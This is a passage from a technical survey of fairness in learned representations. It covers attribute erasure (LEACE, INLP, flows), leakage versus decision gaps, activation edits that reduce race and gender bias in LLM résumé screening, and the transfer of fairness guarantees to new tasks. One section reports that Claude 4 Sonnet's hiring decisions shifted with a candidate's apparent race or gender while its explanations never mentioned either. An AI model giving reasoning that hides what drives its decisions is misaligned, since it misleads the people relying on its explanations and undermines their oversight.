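A single label can cover very different cases. Suppose that half of ill men have a severe form of a disease but only a quarter of ill women do, and that Z would show each case's severity if it were unconstrained. Class-conditional invariance requires Z to have the same distribution among ill men and ill women. The encoder must therefore represent some severe cases in men as mild, represent some mild cases in women as severe, or leave severity out of Z. Parikh and colleagues object that the same Z then means different things in the two groups. This may do little harm if the model only has to detect the disease, but a hospital that used the model's score to decide whom to treat first could make serious mistakes.

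Weaker conditions avoid some of this loss. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues also tried aligning the score instead of the whole representation. With marginal alignment, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81, but the equalized odds gap was still 0.26. With class-conditional alignment, the AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.88, and the equalized odds gap was 0.02.

A penalty only on differences between the groups' average scores within each outcome class brought those averages together, but the equalized odds gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08, no better than the 0.055 from ordinary training. As with linear guardedness, groups can have equal average scores but different shares of scores above a threshold.

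### Which methods removed sex from the X-rays

Parikh and colleagues chose flows because more popular methods had failed. On the X-rays, they first tried both marginal and class-conditional adversarial training, with eight adversary strengths and five random starts. For oedema, newly trained attackers still recovered sex from both versions with an AUROC of about 0.95. But the marginal version had an equalized odds gap of only 0.03, so a small gap in decisions is not evidence that the representation has lost the attribute.

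They then tried 51 configurations of many methods on the oedema task with its natural base rates, training each once. The table shows a selection, with the range across settings.

| Method | AUROC for oedema | Strongest attacker's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Compression only | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| Flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 |
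| Ensemble of adversaries | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

LEACE left sex as easy to recover as before, because the strongest attackers were nonlinear. Obliviator removed almost all the information an attacker could use but lowered the AUROC for oedema by more than 0.08. None of the six flow settings met the researchers' criterion for removal, and the best one left slightly more leakage than simply compressing the representation. The flows did better on the tabular data, where attackers reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 after marginal alignment. In the main X-ray experiments, attackers still reached 0.60 to 0.64, so removal there was only partial.

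### Why a classifier for A picks up task features

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) explain why methods guided by a classifier can damage information about Y. In both INLP and adversarial training, a classifier that predicts A determines what is removed. If A and Y are correlated, this classifier will often use features that belong to the task. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when other features already identify A perfectly.

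For example, suppose each person's representation consists of a task feature t and an attribute feature g, and that 90% of people have Y = A.

| | t | g |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1, A = 1 (common) | 1 | 1 |
| Y = 0, A = 0 (common) | −1 | −1 |
| Y = 0, A = 1 (rare) | −1 | 2 |
| Y = 1, A = 0 (rare) | 1 | −2 |

The sign of g always gives A. But many linear classifiers use the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest point, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on data that a line can separate. A boundary that uses only g has a margin of 1, because the nearest points are those in the two common combinations. Giving t half as much weight as g raises the margin to 1.34, because t agrees with A in exactly those combinations.

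INLP then removes the direction (1, 2), which mixes the two features. This changes the first coordinate from t to 0.4(2t − g). A task classifier that reads only this coordinate used to give every positive a score of 1, but now gives 0.4 to positives with A = 1 and 1.6 to positives with A = 0. The removal has made a classifier that ignored A depend on it. The sign of the remaining number, 2t − g, still agrees with A for 90% of people, so a second round would remove it too and leave no information about Y.

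To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of A, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it. A good removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. They then froze the classifiers and applied INLP, using data in which A and Y were correlated to varying degrees. On MultiNLI, where A was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. On two tweet tasks, where A was gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

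Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial text with 80% agreement between Y and A, Kumar and colleagues stopped the removal when task accuracy began to fall. Changing A in the text then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the removal.

Adversarial training has a related weakness, because the adversary's accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder has removed A's own features. When A and Y agree for 80% of people, an adversary can reach 80% accuracy from the task features alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder can keep some of A's own features, leave the adversary exactly as accurate, and gain a larger margin on the main task. In their experiments on MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy levelled off at about the rate of agreement between A and Y, as it would if the encoder had removed everything except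 the task features. The adversarially trained classifiers still depended on A, and on the tweets they did so about as much as classifiers trained without an adversary.

The proofs assume a fixed representation with separate coordinates for the two kinds of feature. Real encoders rarely provide this, though the experiments did not rely on it. The argument also suggests removing A within each outcome class as a remedy, because task features are less useful as proxies for A among people with the same Y. Ravfogel and colleagues had used this idea when they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

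### Linear erasure within each outcome class

LEACE does not train a classifier, but the direction it removes contains the same mixture. He and colleagues split the covariance between Z and A into three parts:

Cov(Z, A) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of people with Y = 1. Among people with Y = y, c_y is the covariance between Z and A, ρ_y is the share with A = 1, and μ_y is the average Z. The last term points from μ_0, the average for negatives, to μ_1, the average for positives, which is the direction a linear task classifier needs.

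The formula also proves that when A and Y are correlated, linear guardedness overall conflicts with linear guardedness within each outcome class. Overall guardedness makes the left side zero. If the average positive still differs from the average negative, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, and a linear attacker can recover some information about A within at least one outcome class. An eraser that guards A overall must therefore either leave this leakage or remove the whole linear signal for Y.

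In the running example, a linear score that is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives averages 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. To equalise the averages while keeping positives and negatives 1 apart within each group, an eraser has to add 0.4 to every score in the second group. Positives then score 1 in the first group and 1.4 in the second, so anyone who knows a person's Y can tell their group from the score. The distance between a positive in the first group and a negative in the second also shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so a noisy score will rank more of these pairs wrongly.

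He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the last part of the covariance alone. It uses the general LEACE formula given earlier, but P now projects onto the rescaled directions of c₀ and c₁, so it removes at most two dimensions. Fitting it requires both A and Y, but applying it to new people requires neither. The guarantee covers only averages within each class, so it does not imply equalized odds, as the failure of average matching on the Dutch data shows.

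### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and A was whether the image showed a chest tube. A tube reveals a patient's treatment history and can be treated mathematically like a protected attribute, though it isn't one in the usual sense. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

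The table gives AUROCs on new patients, using vectors from an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Each of the first two attackers is the stronger of a linear and a neural classifier.

| | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
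| Tube, attacker within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, linear attacker within each diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The vectors that LEACE produced passed two standard audits, but among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still use them to predict who had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771. In the first audit, a linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees. In the second, an attacker on new patients reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so the vectors appeared to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

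LEACE also lowered the linear task classifier's AUROC by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. About 73% of LEACE's loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one, as expected from the shift in the running example. After LEACE, the classifier was worse at detecting treated collapsed lungs than untreated ones. Part of TC-LEACE's advantage could come from letting the classifier keep using tubes as a clue, but TC-LEACE also had a higher AUROC than LEACE on images without tubes (0.854 compared with 0.808).

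TC-LEACE is designed to remove leakage within each diagnosis, but it reduced this leakage hardly any more than LEACE did. Both erasers weakened the attackers, but neither stopped the neural one, and the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. One reason is that TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same vectors they released, a neural attacker reached 0.655 within each diagnosis after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. An owner who releases a fixed collection with known labels could do the same, but the benefit would not extend to future patients.

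An audit that ignored the diagnosis would have ranked the erasers wrongly, because the attacker that wasn't given the diagnosis did better after TC-LEACE. He and colleagues argue that if the recipient is allowed to learn the diagnosis, they are also allowed to infer whatever it implies about the tube, and only information about the tube beyond that counts as leakage.

Another method for medical images uses each record's value of A to subtract the average difference between the groups, the same kind of shift as in the running example. This increased leakage within each diagnosis, raising the neural attacker's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944.

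The X-rays provide only one pair of A and Y, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four encoders. After LEACE, attackers who knew Y still recovered A with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, and TC-LEACE lowered this by less than 0.01. For the most strongly correlated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the linear classifier's loss on comparisons between groups. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the most weakly correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one and there is almost no conflict to resolve.

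## Whether an encoded attribute affects decisions

An attacker's accuracy measures how well someone could predict A from Z, but not what the model's own classifier does with that information, which matters more to an applicant who receives only a decision. Three claims need separate evidence: that A can be predicted from Z, that the classifier uses A, and that the decisions differ unfairly between groups.

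### A linear example

Suppose Z has two coordinates, where z₁ measures a person's qualifications and z₂ is 1 for people in the first group and −1 for people in the second. The classifier accepts anyone for whom w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is above zero.

With weights (1, 0), the classifier ignores z₂, even though an attacker can read A from it without error. Switching or erasing a person's z₂ would not change the decision. With weights (1, 0.3), the classifier uses A. When z₁ is between −0.3 and 0.3, it accepts people in the first group and rejects people in the second.

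A classifier can ignore z₂ and still accept the two groups at different rates. Let z₁ be normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of −0.3 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The classifier that ignores z₂ accepts 38% of the first group and 62% of the second. The one that uses z₂ accepts 50% of each, but it achieves this demographic parity by treating people with the same z₁ differently. Which of the two is unfair depends on whether z₁ measures qualifications equally well in both groups.

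The coordinates of a real representation Z aren't labelled with what they encode. To test whether a model uses the protected attribute A, researchers change either a signal of A in the input, such as the name on a résumé, or the part of Z that seems to encode A, and count the decisions that change. Changing Z can give misleading results, because removing a direction that predicts A may also remove task features, as Kumar and colleagues showed for INLP.

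### Leakage and gaps in true positive rates

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage with differences in true positive rates for eight training methods. The two tasks were predicting the sentiment of tweets, with dialect as a proxy for race, and predicting professions from the online biographies, with gender as A. Dialect and sentiment were as strongly correlated in the training tweets as in the INLP experiments, but the test tweets were balanced.

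Two of the methods were new and use a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of people with the same label and mixes those of different groups, either overall or within each outcome class. By contrast, Gate gives the model A as an extra input. The gap below is the root mean square, over all labels, of the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

| Method | Tweets: gap (points) | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: gap (points) | Biographies: leakage |
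|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 14.4 | 86.7% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Three adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Adaptive resampling | 9.4 | 88.4% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| Gate | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Contrastive, overall | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, within each class | 15.9 | 80.1% | 14.8 | 84.9% |

Gate leaks the protected attribute completely, yet it has one of the smallest gaps between groups on both tasks. The overall contrastive method leaks the least, but its gap on the biographies is slightly larger than that of ordinary training. Resampling cut the gap on tweets by three-quarters without changing leakage.

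Shen and colleagues also report that low leakage and small gaps have a correlation of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. These figures are weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because they come from only five families of methods, and the 20,000 points for each family are simulated from a handful of training runs. The individual cases are more convincing, since Gate alone shows that a small gap does not require low leakage.

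The 54.2% is also a lower bound on how accurately dialect can be predicted from the representation. If that model's errors go in the same direction for both sentiments, as the skewed training data would encourage, its predictions alone are enough to identify dialect with 54% to 56% accuracy. The attacker had access to the whole representation and did no better, so it may well have failed to detect some of the dialect information there.

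Related work on language models is consistent with this. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) found, across 19 models, that bias measured inside a model does not necessarily correlate with bias in the tasks it is used for. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that a model's stereotyped associations and its unequal performance across groups can be independent.

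### The same leakage with and without a shortcut

Training on balanced data can stop a network from relying on A while leaving A just as easy to read. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA. The biased training set had 4,975 pictures of blond women, 4,975 of men with other hair colours, and only 25 of blond men and 25 of women with other hair colours. The balanced set had 1,374 pictures of blond men and 2,500 from each of the other three groups.

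A linear attacker recovered gender almost as well from the balanced network (AUROC 0.972) as from the biased one (0.982), but the balanced network was far more accurate in the worst cell, where the biased network was right only 20.8% of the time. On chest X-rays, sex was recoverable from the same architecture with an AUROC of 0.924 after biased training and 0.909 after balanced training. With a different architecture, the AUROC on chest X-rays fell from 0.877 to 0.758, so balancing sometimes reduces both how much of the attribute can be recovered and how much the network uses it.

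OSCAR, a method developed by Achara and colleagues, detects more directly whether a model uses A. It divides images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict A. It then correlates the tested model's ranking with the attribute predictor's, after subtracting what the balanced model's ranking explains. For the biased hair classifier, this correlation was about 0.96. It fell below zero as the researchers added pictures from the rare cells, while leakage hardly changed.

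A correlation between rankings doesn't prove that the network uses the attribute, but the researchers also gave less weight to the regions that OSCAR had linked to gender and more to those linked to hair, without retraining the network. Accuracy in the worst cell rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, compared with an average of 21.1% when they shuffled the weights. The same treatment did little for the X-rays, where worst-cell accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3%, perhaps because signs of sex are spread across the whole image.

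They also removed the single direction that a linear attacker used to predict A, but this barely changed the predictions of either the biased or the balanced networks. The biased hair classifier clearly depended on gender, so a null result from this test does not show that a model ignores A. The model may be using A through other directions.

### Parity by inferring the group

Penalizing unequal decisions can even make A easier to recover from a network. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores. They used every ordered pair of nine labels as task and protected attribute, and tried 12 penalty strengths for each of the 72 pairs. In 71 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make A easier for a linear classifier to recover from the last layer, and the trend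 was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict which faces annotators had called attractive, the classifier's accuracy for gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

The penalty rewards a network for inferring the group from a photograph, because the network can then apply group-specific thresholds, which Lipton and colleagues had proved to be the most accurate way to achieve parity. The weights (1, 0.3) also apply group-specific thresholds in the linear example.

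To see whether the networks behaved like this, Lohaus and colleagues built a model that does it openly. It has two outputs, f(x) for the task and g(x) for the group, and its final score is

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

Both outputs are linear functions of the same last layer, so merging them into a single output gives a network with the same architecture as the penalised one. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, F matched the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a second penalised network did when trained from a different random start.

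They then replaced each person's g(x) with the median value for the other group. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they just retrained the network. Massaging the training labels gave similar results, with up to 35% of decisions changing. In the task of recognising smiling, the original gap was small and the penalty narrowed it only from 0.15 to 0.10. Few decisions changed, and the test was inconclusive.

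The experiment changes an input to the imitation, not to the penalised network, and two networks can agree on most decisions for different reasons. But the rise in leakage makes the simple explanation more likely. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the result to hold for methods that remove A from the representation, because those methods try to prevent this separation of the groups.

Removing A from Z doesn't guarantee that people are treated alike. In the linear example, an encoder could output only z₁ + 0.3z₂. This number has the same distribution in both groups, so no attacker can recover A from it. But the encoder has used A to hide A, so two people with equal qualifications get different values, much as in Zhang and colleagues' toy model that subtracts A.

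### The objection to different treatment

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids setting different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as a remedy for past disadvantage.

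Lohaus and colleagues argue that some parity-trained networks violate this doctrine. They think it makes no difference that the network infers the group from a photograph instead of receiving it as data. Courts also accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as systematically better treatment of similarly situated people from another group. Their explicit model adjusts scores by inferred group, and the penalised networks make nearly the same decisions. A similar moral objection is that some rejected applicants would have been accepted with the same task score and a different apparent gender.

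One reply is that parity in acceptance rates may require either taking the group into account or making the scores less informative. When the groups' scores have different distributions, a single cut-off generally accepts the groups at different rates, so someone who wants parity for good reasons has to accept one of these two measures.

A second reply is that people with equal scores may not be similarly situated. If the training labels understate one group's performance, members of that group are more qualified than others with the same scores, and the adjustment corrects the error. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence only when the labels do not directly measure performance and are known to be biased. It seems right to require some evidence of bias, because without such evidence the adjustment is hard to justify to someone rejected as a result.

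Legal writers disagree about how much the method matters. As Lohaus and colleagues summarise the debate, Joshua Kroll and co-authors consider it safest to build non-discrimination into a system's design, and riskier to correct scores afterwards. Deborah Hellman argues that using a protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent. Jason Bent replies that training with race data and a fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the answer depends on how a particular system behaves on particular data. They call for legal reform to permit such methods. European law gives more room for remedying indirect discrimination.

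### Language models that screen job candidates

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to stop language models from using race and gender without retraining them. They paired applications that had the same résumé but different names, one suggesting a Black candidate and the other a white candidate, or one a woman and the other a man. They measured bias as the difference in how often the model recommended an interview for each group. They used 111 real résumés from information technology.

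Their method edits the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. They first ran the model on artificial hiring and lending scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation and the result scaled to length 1, gives a direction u for race and another for gender. The target b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The model then processes real résumés with every activation v replaced by

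v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b) u,

where the sum runs over the two directions. With a single direction, if the groups' averages along u are 4 and 2, the target is 3, and an activation at 3.7 moves back by 0.7. Simply setting the position to zero made some models unable to give valid answers.

The edit resembles linear erasure but does not guarantee that a linear classifier can no longer detect the attribute. Suppose the group averages differ by (1, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The edit removes the direction (1, 0.5), which leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) that a linear classifier could still detect. Karvonen and Marks aim to neutralise the attribute's effect on decisions, and accept that the model may still represent it.

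They compared the edit with four written instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity. With bare résumés, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open models tested showed less than 2 points of bias. Adding Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture raised the bias of one of these models, Mistral Small, from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed a racial bias of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

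Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, and it persisted when the researchers deleted every reference to diversity from the company's text. The bias was not visible in the models' explanations. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

The edit typically reduced bias to below 1 point in the open models, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black or a predominantly white university, although the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. The side effects varied between models. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic setting.

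| Model | Change in MMLU (points) | Interview rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for the smallest model, whose overall rate rose by 13.5 points. The largest average gap they report is 12 points, and closing it by raising one group's rate to match the other's would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit evidently raised interview rates across all groups.

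The paired design tests whether the model uses A, because nothing else in the application changes. It doesn't show whether real groups of applicants would be accepted at equal rates, since their résumés differ in other ways too.

### Later tests on language models

Studies from 2026 confirm the direction of the bias but don't test the edit. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations, and stated each candidate's attributes explicitly. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often. A comparison of ten of these models with their versions from before that training showed that it had amplified all three effects. Correcting for race and gender alone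 could therefore leave a serious bias against disabled candidates in place.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a preference for women in Japanese too, averaging 0.16 points on a ten-point scale across five models. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but this was almost inevitable because only the name differed within each pair. Real résumés contain other clues, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that language models can infer gender from hobbies and activities in anonymised résumés, and ethnicity from the languages listed.

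Other experiments support the idea that encoding an attribute and using it are partly separate inside language models. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2 9B. This weakened the model's association of professions with race and gender without impairing its ability to identify the group a name suggests. The method was not reliable, since removing some features linked to education made bias worse. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied a model that predicts how demographic groups answer surveys and so is meant to use the attribute. The model's internal arrangement of the groups partly matched their real differences of opinion, but swapping the group named in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error.

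### When to aim for low leakage

Low leakage is the right goal when the recipient should not learn A at all. If a hospital shares patient vectors that reveal race, the disclosure itself is the harm, whatever decisions follow, and equal error rates in the hospital's own model do not prevent it.

It is also a sensible goal when the owner gives Z to people whose tasks are unknown, because nobody can test the decisions of classifiers that haven't been built yet. The bound from Madras and colleagues then limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier that reads only Z. But this protection depends on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every distribution of people. If Z takes at least two values, there could be a population in which everyone in the first group has one value and everyone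 in the second has another. A classifier that separates those two values would then have a gap of 1.

When an organisation controls the classifier and makes one known kind of decision, it should usually measure outcomes directly. It needs the rates of positive decisions or errors in each group, depending on its definition of fairness, and paired tests if it also wants to check for different treatment. Lower leakage does not make these measurements unnecessary. After TEMPER removed most of the gender information from face vectors, the system still wrongly rejected more women than men.

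Outcome tests can reveal bias only under the conditions tested. For example, the hiring models appeared unbiased until their input included information about Meta. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise concludes that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations that models encode. High leakage is therefore a reason to test decisions in more varied and realistic settings, even where it is not a reason to erase the attribute.

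## New tasks and new populations

A fairness test applies to one version of a model, one task and one population. After removing the protected attribute A, an organisation may reuse the representation for new predictions, train the encoder further, or deploy the model in another hospital or country. A fairness guarantee can hold after one of these changes but fail after another.

### Four kinds of change

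Madras and colleagues bound the demographic parity gap or the equalized odds gap of every classifier that takes the representation Z as input. The table shows when each bound still holds, assuming it was originally correct.

| Change | Bound on the demographic parity gap | Bound on the equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier, same label, same encoder | Holds | Holds |
| New label, same population, same encoder | Holds | Covers only the original label |
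| Further training of the encoder | Lapses | Lapses |
| New population | Lapses, unless each group's distribution of Z stays the same | Lapses, unless the distribution stays the same within each outcome class |

Both bounds still hold when the classifier is retrained on a fixed Z, because they already cover every classifier. Linear guardedness also still holds. But a guarantee about the old model's scores or decisions no longer applies, since the new classifier produces different ones.

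Demographic parity does not involve the label Y, so a bound on the demographic parity gap holds for any new label. For equalized odds, a new label sorts people into different outcome classes, and the old bound does not cover differences between groups within the new classes.

Further training changes Z itself. Suppose an encoder assigns zero weight to a feature that reveals the group. If this feature would help predict the new label, the derivative of the new loss with respect to its weight is nonzero, so the first training step puts the feature back into Z.

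A new population changes the distribution of Z even if the encoder stays the same. Class-conditional invariance still holds when only the base rates change, as the experiments with altered base rates showed.

### New labels on health insurance data

Madras and colleagues tested the second kind of change on the Heritage Health data, which contain insurance claims and physicians' records for more than 60,000 patients. The original label was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero. The protected attribute A was whether the patient was over 70. The new labels were whether the patient had filed a claim that year for each of the ten most common of 46 groups of medical conditions. Between 9% and 60% of patients had filed a claim, depending on the group.

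Madras et al. trained LAFTR with its equalized odds objective and included the decoder so that the representation Z would keep information for other tasks. They left out the classifier for the Charlson index because this worked better, so the Charlson label was used only to determine which patients the adversary compared. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict each condition, with no fairness constraint, on test-set patients who had not been used to train the encoder.

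One baseline predicted each condition directly from the original data. The other three used the internal representation of a network trained to predict the Charlson index in the ordinary way, with a fairness penalty, or against an adversary that saw only the network's output and the true label. The gap below is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, averaged over the ten conditions. The last column shows how accurately a new attacker predicted age group. Always guessing "under 70" would be right about 74% of the time.

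| Input to the new classifier | Average equalized odds gap | Conditions with the smallest gap | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.261 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary representation | 0.244 | 1 | 78.7% |
| Representation trained with a penalty | 0.232 | 1 | 78.4% |
| Representation trained against an output-only adversary | 0.249 | 1 | 78.7% |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 7 | 76.1% |

LAFTR's average gap was about 40% smaller than that of a classifier trained on the original data. (The paper's text gives the improvement as about 20%, which doesn't match the gaps it lists.) LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other representations. The penalty and the output-only adversary barely helped on new labels because they act only on the output for the original task.

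The improvement varied by condition code. The gap fell from 0.42 to 0.20 for NEUMENT, but only from 0.51 to 0.44 for METAB3. Improvement was not guaranteed for either code, because the bound for equalized odds concerned the Charlson index. The encoder also had not removed age completely, since the attacker still did about two points better than guessing.

A later test by Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) was less favourable. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, they object that most studies evaluate a representation only on the label used to train it. In such a study, a researcher could replace Z with a single bit, the classifier's decision, and report the same accuracy and fairness, even though that bit would be useless for most other tasks. Pouget and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from US census records and the Heritage Health data, with four new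 labels for each, some closely related to the original label and others almost unrelated.

The methods did reasonably well on closely related labels and worse on the others. Methods that relied more on reconstructing the input, and less on the original label, tended to transfer better, which supports the choice Madras and colleagues made. But some supposedly fair representations led to larger demographic parity gaps than a classifier trained without regard for fairness. This cannot happen with a representation that has marginal invariance, because the parity bound covers every label. So these representations must still have contained information about A, which tests on the original label alone had not revealed.

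### Two labels that cannot both be safe

Equalized odds has a deeper problem with new labels, which better training can't solve. Suppose Y in the running example is whether a person repays a loan, and a firm wants to use the same representation to predict Y′, whether a person pays rent on time. In both groups, 80% of people who repay loans also pay rent on time, compared with 30% of people who don't repay loans.

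| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Repays loan, pays rent on time | 480 | 160 |
| Repays loan, pays rent late | 120 | 40 |
| Defaults, pays rent on time | 120 | 240 |
| Defaults, pays rent late | 280 | 560 |

Let Z be the true value of Y. Z then has class-conditional invariance, so every classifier based on Z satisfies equalized odds for loans. The most accurate way to predict Y′ from Z is to predict that people who repay loans will pay their rent on time, which is right for 74% of people. This rule correctly classifies 480 of the 600 punctual tenants in the first group but only 160 of the 400 in the second, so the true positive rates are 80% and 40%. The false positive rates are 30% and 7%. A landlord who cares only about accuracy would therefore treat the groups very unequally, even though the representation guarantees equalized odds for loans.

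Adding Y′ to Z would let an honest landlord predict rent payments perfectly and so satisfy equalized odds. But a landlord who wanted to favour the first group could still use Y. *Impossibility results for fair representations*, by Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, proves more generally that if Z allows perfect prediction of two different labels, and at least one has unequal base rates, Z cannot guarantee equalized odds for both.

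The proof treats each label as a classifier for the other. If Y satisfies equalized odds for Y′ and Y′ satisfies it for Y, the four combinations of Y and Y′ must occur in the same proportions in both groups, so each label has equal base rates. The theorem's statement omits one trivial exception, where the second label is the opposite of the first. Conditioning on one is then the same as conditioning on the other, so a guarantee for one covers both.

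The theorem requires perfect accuracy on both labels and protection against every possible classifier. Neither condition held in the health insurance experiment, so the theorem doesn't contradict the improvement there. It does mean that an owner who wants an equalized odds guarantee for many labels needs to know those labels in advance, and even then usually has to give up some accuracy.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that two sets of features can each be safe alone but allow the largest possible gap when used together. A guarantee about Z therefore does not cover a recipient who combines Z with other columns, even if those columns reveal nothing about A by themselves.

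### Fine-tuning a debiased language model

People usually adapt a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training the whole encoder further on data for that task. No bound on Z still applies after fine-tuning, so whether any benefit remains has to be tested empirically.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that some of the effect of debiasing carries over to a new task. They first fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on one task with a debiasing method. They then replaced the classifier and fine-tuned the whole model on a second task without debiasing. In one set of experiments, both tasks were to detect hate speech, on posts from the social network Gab and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Ordinary classifiers tend to flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". The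 debiasing method penalised the model when removing a group term such as "Muslim" changed its prediction.

Jin and colleagues computed the bias score below on 77,000 sentences generated from templates. For each group term, they measured how far the false positive rate for sentences with that term differs from the overall rate, then added up these differences.

| Training | Bias on final task: Gab | Bias on final task: Stormfront |
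|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other task first, no debiasing | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other task first, with debiasing | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with debiasing | 4.2 | 3.8 |

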